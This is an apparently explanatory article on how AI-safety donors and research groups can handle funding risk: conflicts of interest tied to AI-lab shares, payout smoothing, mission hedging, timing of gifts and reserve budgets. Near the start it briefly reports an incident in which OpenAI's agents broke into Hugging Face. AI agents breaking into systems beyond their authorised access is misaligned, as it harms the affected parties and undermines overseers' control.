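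Funders also leave for reasons unrelated to markets. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given safety researchers and others $5 million to $6 million a year, closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional obstacles to making certain kinds of grants. The Navigation Fund, created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived.

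### When AI wealth pays for checks on AI companies

Redwood Research helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient had granted Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, and Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. There is no evidence that these ties influenced the investigation, but anyone who disliked the findings could point to them.

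Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy suits this work because governments move more slowly. He said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Berger thinks groups like Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

The size of the founders' pledge suggests how strong the conflict of interest could become. At $112.71 a share, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the pledge's value by $1.5 billion, about four fifths of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. A charity hoping for some of that money might hesitate to publish a damaging finding about Anthropic, even if no donor mentions it. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become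 a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to review it.

Coefficient has tried to remove its own financial interest. On 22 October it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Because the charity receives any gains, Coefficient's advice on AI policy is easier to trust.

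Moving shares to a charity removes the donor's chance of personal profit, but it may not end the conflict of interest. The nonprofit that now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake will have more to give away if the shares rise, so a donor who cares about its causes could still want the company to do well.

Research groups can also refuse the money. METR, which tests frontier models, doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Astralis Foundation turns down money from major AI companies and all their employees, but Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. Several other groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, had no published policy on donations from lab employees that Transformer could find.

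A subtler danger is that donors with AI shares will choose research that suits the labs. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group to serve Anthropic's interests. Tallinn is a counterexample, since SFF's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of Anthropic shares. Outsiders can judge a funder partly by whether it ever funds work that would cost the labs money.

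A slump would make these conflicts harder to avoid. A group with several willing donors can refuse a gift from a lab's employees, but if its other donors cut back, it may have to choose between taking the gift and laying off researchers.

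## Planning grants and reserves for a downturn

A foundation can keep up its grants in a slump only if it owns assets that haven't lost value or is willing to sell at low prices. A research group needs cash it is free to spend. Both kinds of reserve are much easier to build before prices fall.

### How much to keep in AI shares

Lewars (2026) argues in *Most donors get risk wrong* that many donors take risks in the wrong place, betting a fortune on a single company and then giving the money only to the safest charities. When Anthropic let staff sell shares in April, staff offered fewer than buyers wanted. Keeping the shares has paid off so far, but Lewars cites a study of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926, most of which returned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills.

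Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% in AI-related shares. The table compares this portfolio with two more cautious ones in a slump and a boom, ignoring interest on the bonds.

| How the foundation holds $10 billion | AI shares halve, other assets lose a fifth | AI shares double, other assets gain a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% AI, 40% other assets | $6.2 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 50% AI, 40% other assets, 10% short-term government bonds | $6.7 billion | $15.4 billion |
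| 20% AI, 80% other assets | $7.4 billion | $12.8 billion |

The bonds in the middle row would cover two years of grants at $500 million a year, so the foundation could keep paying in full during a slump without selling shares at low prices. In exchange, it would have $1 billion less in a boom.

Lewars also uses a two-year period, recommending that donors work out what they can securely commit over that time. Lewars argues that a single grant the donor can't renew is often worse than no grant, because it may lead a group to hire people it then has to dismiss. Donors who can't yet sell their shares, such as most Anthropic staff, can still promise no more than the cash they have.

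### How much to pay out each year

American private foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year on grants and other qualifying costs. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, they held $1.64 trillion at the end of 2024, which implies a minimum of $82 billion. They reportedly gave $105 billion that year, or about 6.4% of those assets.

If the foundation with 60% in AI shares pays out 5% of its current assets, the slump cuts its grants at once from $500 million to $310 million. It could instead pay 5% of its average assets over three years. Ignoring later returns and withdrawals, its grants would then fall in steps:

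| Year after the fall | 5% of current assets | 5% of the three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| First | $310 million | $437 million |
| Second | $310 million | $373 million |
| Third | $310 million | $310 million |

Averaging gives research groups time to adjust and $190 million more over three years, but the money comes out of a fortune that has already shrunk. If the foundation raises it by selling AI shares and the share price later returns to its old level, the shares it sold will be worth $380 million. If prices never recover, averaging only delays the cut and leaves the foundation with less to give afterwards.

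Averaging also slows the recovery. If the fortune returned to $10 billion after three years at $6.2 billion, the next payout would be $373 million instead of $500 million. That would be below the 5% minimum, although American foundations can generally count extra grants from the previous five years towards it.

A foundation that wants its money to last has good reason to smooth its payouts, but one that thinks the next few years are decisive for AI may want to spend much faster. Cook and Corlouer modelled how quickly safety donors should spend to make advanced AI go well in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They tentatively recommended spending at least 5% of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Donors were spending at most 3% at the time.

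*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which the recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if advanced AI was close. Its author said the model was not correct. The gap between its answer and the later model's is a good reason not to treat either as a rule.

Spending quickly also protects against a crash, because a foundation can't lose money it has already given away. A $10 billion foundation that spends 35% of its remaining assets each year would have about $2.7 billion left after three years, ignoring returns. A crash in the fourth year would then reduce its lifetime giving far less than if it had spent slowly, but the research groups it had supported would still have to find new donors.

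### When a safety donor should own AI shares

Mission hedging means holding investments that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, gives the example of a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise, and the foundation has more money when it can do more good.

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its money, sees how bad the problem becomes, and then spends everything on reducing it. Moving a small amount from asset *B* to asset *A* changes the good it can expect to do in proportion to

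*E*[*V*] × *E*[*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ] + (*β*ᴬ − *β*ᴮ) × Cov(*V*, *m*) + Cov(*V*, *ε*ᴬ − *ε*ᴮ)

*V* is the good that one more dollar would do, *E* is the average over possible outcomes, and Cov measures whether two things tend to rise together. The first term favours assets with a higher expected return, *r*. The middle term covers the stock market as a whole, where *m* is the market's return above that of a safe investment and *β* is how strongly an asset moves with the market. The last term, the mission hedge, favours assets whose own ups and downs, *ε*, coincide with the times when money is most useful.

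Roth Tran points out that a charity training unemployed people needs more money in a recession, so it may want investments that don't fall with the market. A safety donor could be in the same position if other donors cut their grants in a slump, and this could be a reason against holding AI shares.

Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (2018) extended the idea to AI and illustrated it with climate change. Suppose a $1 million endowment earns $50,000 a year in an ordinary portfolio. In fossil fuel shares, it earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, with each equally likely. Each $1,000 of grants buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. The ordinary portfolio then buys an average of 2,750 healthy years, while the fossil fuel shares buy 3,050 despite earning 30% less on average.

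For AI, the hope is that rapid progress would both raise AI share prices and make safety research more urgent. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares may instead crash in the scenarios where AI goes badly and donations are needed most. It also gives the counterargument that a fall in AI shares would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected, which would make safety research less urgent.

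In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's shares nearly halved while its sales were still growing. A donor holding those shares would have had less money, but the safety problem would have been no smaller, so the episode doesn't fit either account neatly.

In *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* (2022), Michael Dickens found that share returns were only weakly correlated with industry revenue growth and AI progress. Across whole industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns averaged 0.21, or 0.04 after subtracting movements in the wider market. The correlation with progress on AI tests was 0.17 for semiconductor shares and 0.15 for the S&P 500.

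Dickens concluded that a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money would usually do more good than a mission hedge. The data on AI tests ended in 2019, before the current boom, so the link may now be stronger. Borrowing to invest is also risky in a slump, because lenders can force a donor to sell at low prices.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* explains that an investment's expected benefit depends on whether it pays off when each dollar does more good. A dollar doesn't do more good in a bad future if it is too late for research to help. The next table shows which mix of outcomes would justify holding AI shares for a donor starting with $100 million. The amounts and the good done per dollar are invented.

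| Outcome | Value of AI shares | Value of diversified portfolio | Good done per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances fast and its shares double | $200 million | $120 million | 3 units |
| AI keeps advancing but investors leave | $50 million | $90 million | 4 units |
| AI disappoints and its shares halve | $50 million | $90 million | 1 unit |

If the chances are 25%, 25% and 50% from top to bottom, both portfolios do 225 units of good on average. If the chance that investors leave falls to 10% and the chance that AI disappoints rises to 65%, AI shares do about 10% more good than the diversified portfolio. If those chances are 40% and 35%, the diversified portfolio does about 7% more good.

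Three units may be too high, because many other safety donors also own AI shares and would become richer in the same boom. If each $1 million did only 2 units of good in a boom, the diversified portfolio would do more good at the original chances, by 195 units to 175. A donor's best choice therefore depends on what other donors own. Safety donors already have so much AI wealth that most of them should probably sell some of it when they can.

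Mission hedging also assumes that the investment doesn't make the problem worse. Roth Tran cites a model in which ethical investors would have to account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting company to make it cleaner, so a small purchase of listed shares should have little effect. Hillebrandt warns that early funding for a startup carries a greater risk of this, because the company might not exist without it. The safety donors who invested in Anthropic's first funding round took that risk.

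Owning AI shares could also bias a donor against some work. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* gives the example of campaigns to stop or pause AI development. A fund that owns many chip and software companies would reduce a donor's stake in any one lab, but a successful pause could still hurt most of those companies.

Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It suits a foundation that works on one problem and can survive a bad year for its shares. It is a poor choice for a research group's reserves, because the group has to pay salaries whatever happens.

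### Whether to give now or wait for a slump

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman argued for giving early. If other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, a donor who splits $200,000 evenly between the two years raises its budgets to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Moving the second $100,000 to this year would add 9% to this year's budget and take only 1% from next year's. It would also help the charity grow enough to use next year's larger budget well.

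Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, its IPO might take years, or its staff might want to fund other things. Some people who replied doubted that employees would stay generous once they were rich. Another pointed out that new money wouldn't reach every cause equally, since Anthropic's staff are unlikely to pay for campaigns to pause AI. Donors who support such campaigns therefore have less reason to hurry their donations.

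Events have mostly supported Kaufman's forecast. The IPO happened seven months before the June 2027 date forecast on a prediction market, at about five times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman mentioned. Safety funding roughly tripled in 2026 even before most staff could sell their shares, so a dollar given in 2025 made up a larger part of the total than one given in 2026. The staff money is still to come, so a dollar given this winter should likewise make up a larger part of the total than one given after that money arrives.

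A severe slump would favor waiting. Suppose other donors might give Kaufman's charity only $500,000 next year instead of $10 million. In that slump, the second $100,000 would add 20% to its budget. If the percentage increase is a fair measure of the good done, waiting is better only if the chance of such a slump is above about 43%. A milder slump would weaken the case for waiting.

There are other reasons to hold money back. Researchers might be easier to hire in a slump, because labs pay their staff partly in shares, and the gap with nonprofit salaries narrows when share prices fall. Donors may also know more in a year about which projects work. But they learn much of this by funding projects and seeing the results, so they will learn less if they all wait.

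Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a bolder case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think a donor who expects AI to transform the world could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing. They would have the donor spend most of it during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

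Critics reply that other future donors own AI shares too. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would provide half of this year's safety funding. If the donor waits until it has $10 billion, but other donors' $100 billion has also grown tenfold to $1 trillion, the donor will provide only about 1% of the available money. Waiting is also dangerous if the most important decisions come earlier, or if a crash comes before the spending starts.

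Donors who wait to give can make it harder for charities to plan. *Why waiting to donate harms charities* describes a common approach in which donors watch a fundraiser until the last minute and give only if the charity is still short. If many donors do this, the charity can't tell whether it will have enough money to continue as usual.

A foundation can give its money at different times. It could fund work now that takes years, such as training researchers or setting up a laboratory. It could also sign multi-year grants, so that research groups know what they will receive, and hold the money for later payments in government bonds. It could still set aside some uncommitted money for groups that lose other donors in a slump.

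### How much a research group should keep in reserve

A group's reserve should last at least as long as it takes to replace a lost grant. Manifund gives dates for several funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. For some programmes, Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months. Lightcone Commons closed its first round in August and hadn't published results by 1 November, although at least one applicant had learned of its award by then.

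An application can also fail. A small fund for research on keeping AI systems correctable funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. A group could easily wait seven months for a new grant, including a month to write the application and another for the payment to arrive. Six months of reserves is therefore a bare minimum, and a group that gets half its income from one donor would be safer with nine to twelve months.

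Only unrestricted cash counts as reserves. A group can spend a restricted grant only on what the donor specifies, such as testing one kind of model, and may have to return the money if it spends it on rent instead. So a group with a large bank balance can still be unable to pay its staff.

Before accepting a multi-year grant, the group should check when the money arrives and what would let the donor stop paying. A three-year grant paid at the start protects the group much better than three yearly payments that each need approval. Staggering the end dates of its grants also keeps the group from having to renew them all during the worst part of a slump.

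Hiring is the hardest decision to reverse. If a group expects a grant and hires ten researchers at $180,000 a year each, it takes on $1.8 million in yearly costs before receiving any money. A safer rule is to hire only when signed grants and spare reserves cover the larger payroll for at least a year. A group that follows this rule will grow more slowly in a boom and may lose some good candidates.

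### A twelve-month budget after a donor halves its grant

Suppose a group has a budget for 20 posts, two of them vacant, and spends $400,000 a month. Salaries and related costs take $300,000, computing takes $50,000, and rent, travel and everything else take the remaining $50,000. Its largest donor provides $200,000 a month, and other sources provide another $200,000. It has $1.2 million in unrestricted reserves, enough to cover three months of spending without any income.

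In January the largest donor halves its grant. The group now receives $300,000 a month but spends $400,000, so it has to take the difference from its reserves.

| Reserves at the end of | No cuts | 15% cut from April | 45% cut from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| June | $600,000 | $780,000 | $600,000 |
| September | $300,000 | $660,000 | $300,000 |
| December | $0 | $540,000 | $540,000 |

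A 15% cut in April saves $60,000 a month. The group could do this without laying anyone off by leaving the two vacant posts unfilled ($30,000), reducing its computing by 40% ($20,000) and cancelling travel and events ($10,000). It would still be drawing $40,000 a month from its reserves at the end of the year, but it would have more than 13 months to find another donor.

If the organization waited until October, it would have to save $180,000 a month to end the year with the same reserves. In addition to the earlier savings, it would have to dismiss eight of its 18 staff. It would have to cut further to cover severance pay.

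If half of the original reserve was restricted to a project that hadn't started, a group making no cuts would run out of money for salaries at the end of June.

If the director and board agree on the order of cuts in advance, they are more likely to make a decision in April. For instance, they could agree to stop hiring when reserves fall below nine months of spending, and to shrink computing and travel budgets when reserves fall below six. Below three months, they would close the least important project or look for another group to take it over. The group in the example had exactly three months of reserves before its donor cut anything, so it would have reached the last stage as soon as it started drawing on them.

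The order of cuts should depend on what the group does. Cutting computing by 40% may be harmless for a policy group but could end the main project of a team that tests models. Dismissing a junior researcher may save little if nobody else can run the experiments. Managers should also keep enough money to finish work that others rely on, hand over data and pay what they owe.

### Common failures and their early signs

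| Failure | Early sign |
|---|---|
| A foundation promises more than it can pay in a crash | Its grants for the next two years exceed its cash and bonds |
| A group counts a likely grant as cash | The budget includes money without a signed agreement |
| Several donors cut their grants together | Their fortunes depend on the same few companies |
| Restricted money hides a shortage | Total cash is steady while unrestricted cash falls |
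| A group hires too quickly | Payroll grows faster than signed funding |
| Managers cut too late | They postpone the decision each time a funder delays its answer |
| A funder closes or changes its priorities | Grant staff leave, or a programme stops taking applications |

A published grant recommendation doesn't guarantee payment. In October, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant three days after announcing its awards. The recipient had already received an earlier, faster grant but lost the rest.

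A late grant decision isn't necessarily bad news. The fund acknowledged that its 2026 process had delayed grant decisions, but it recommended more than twice the maximum it had originally estimated. A group waiting for that money would still have needed enough cash to last until September.
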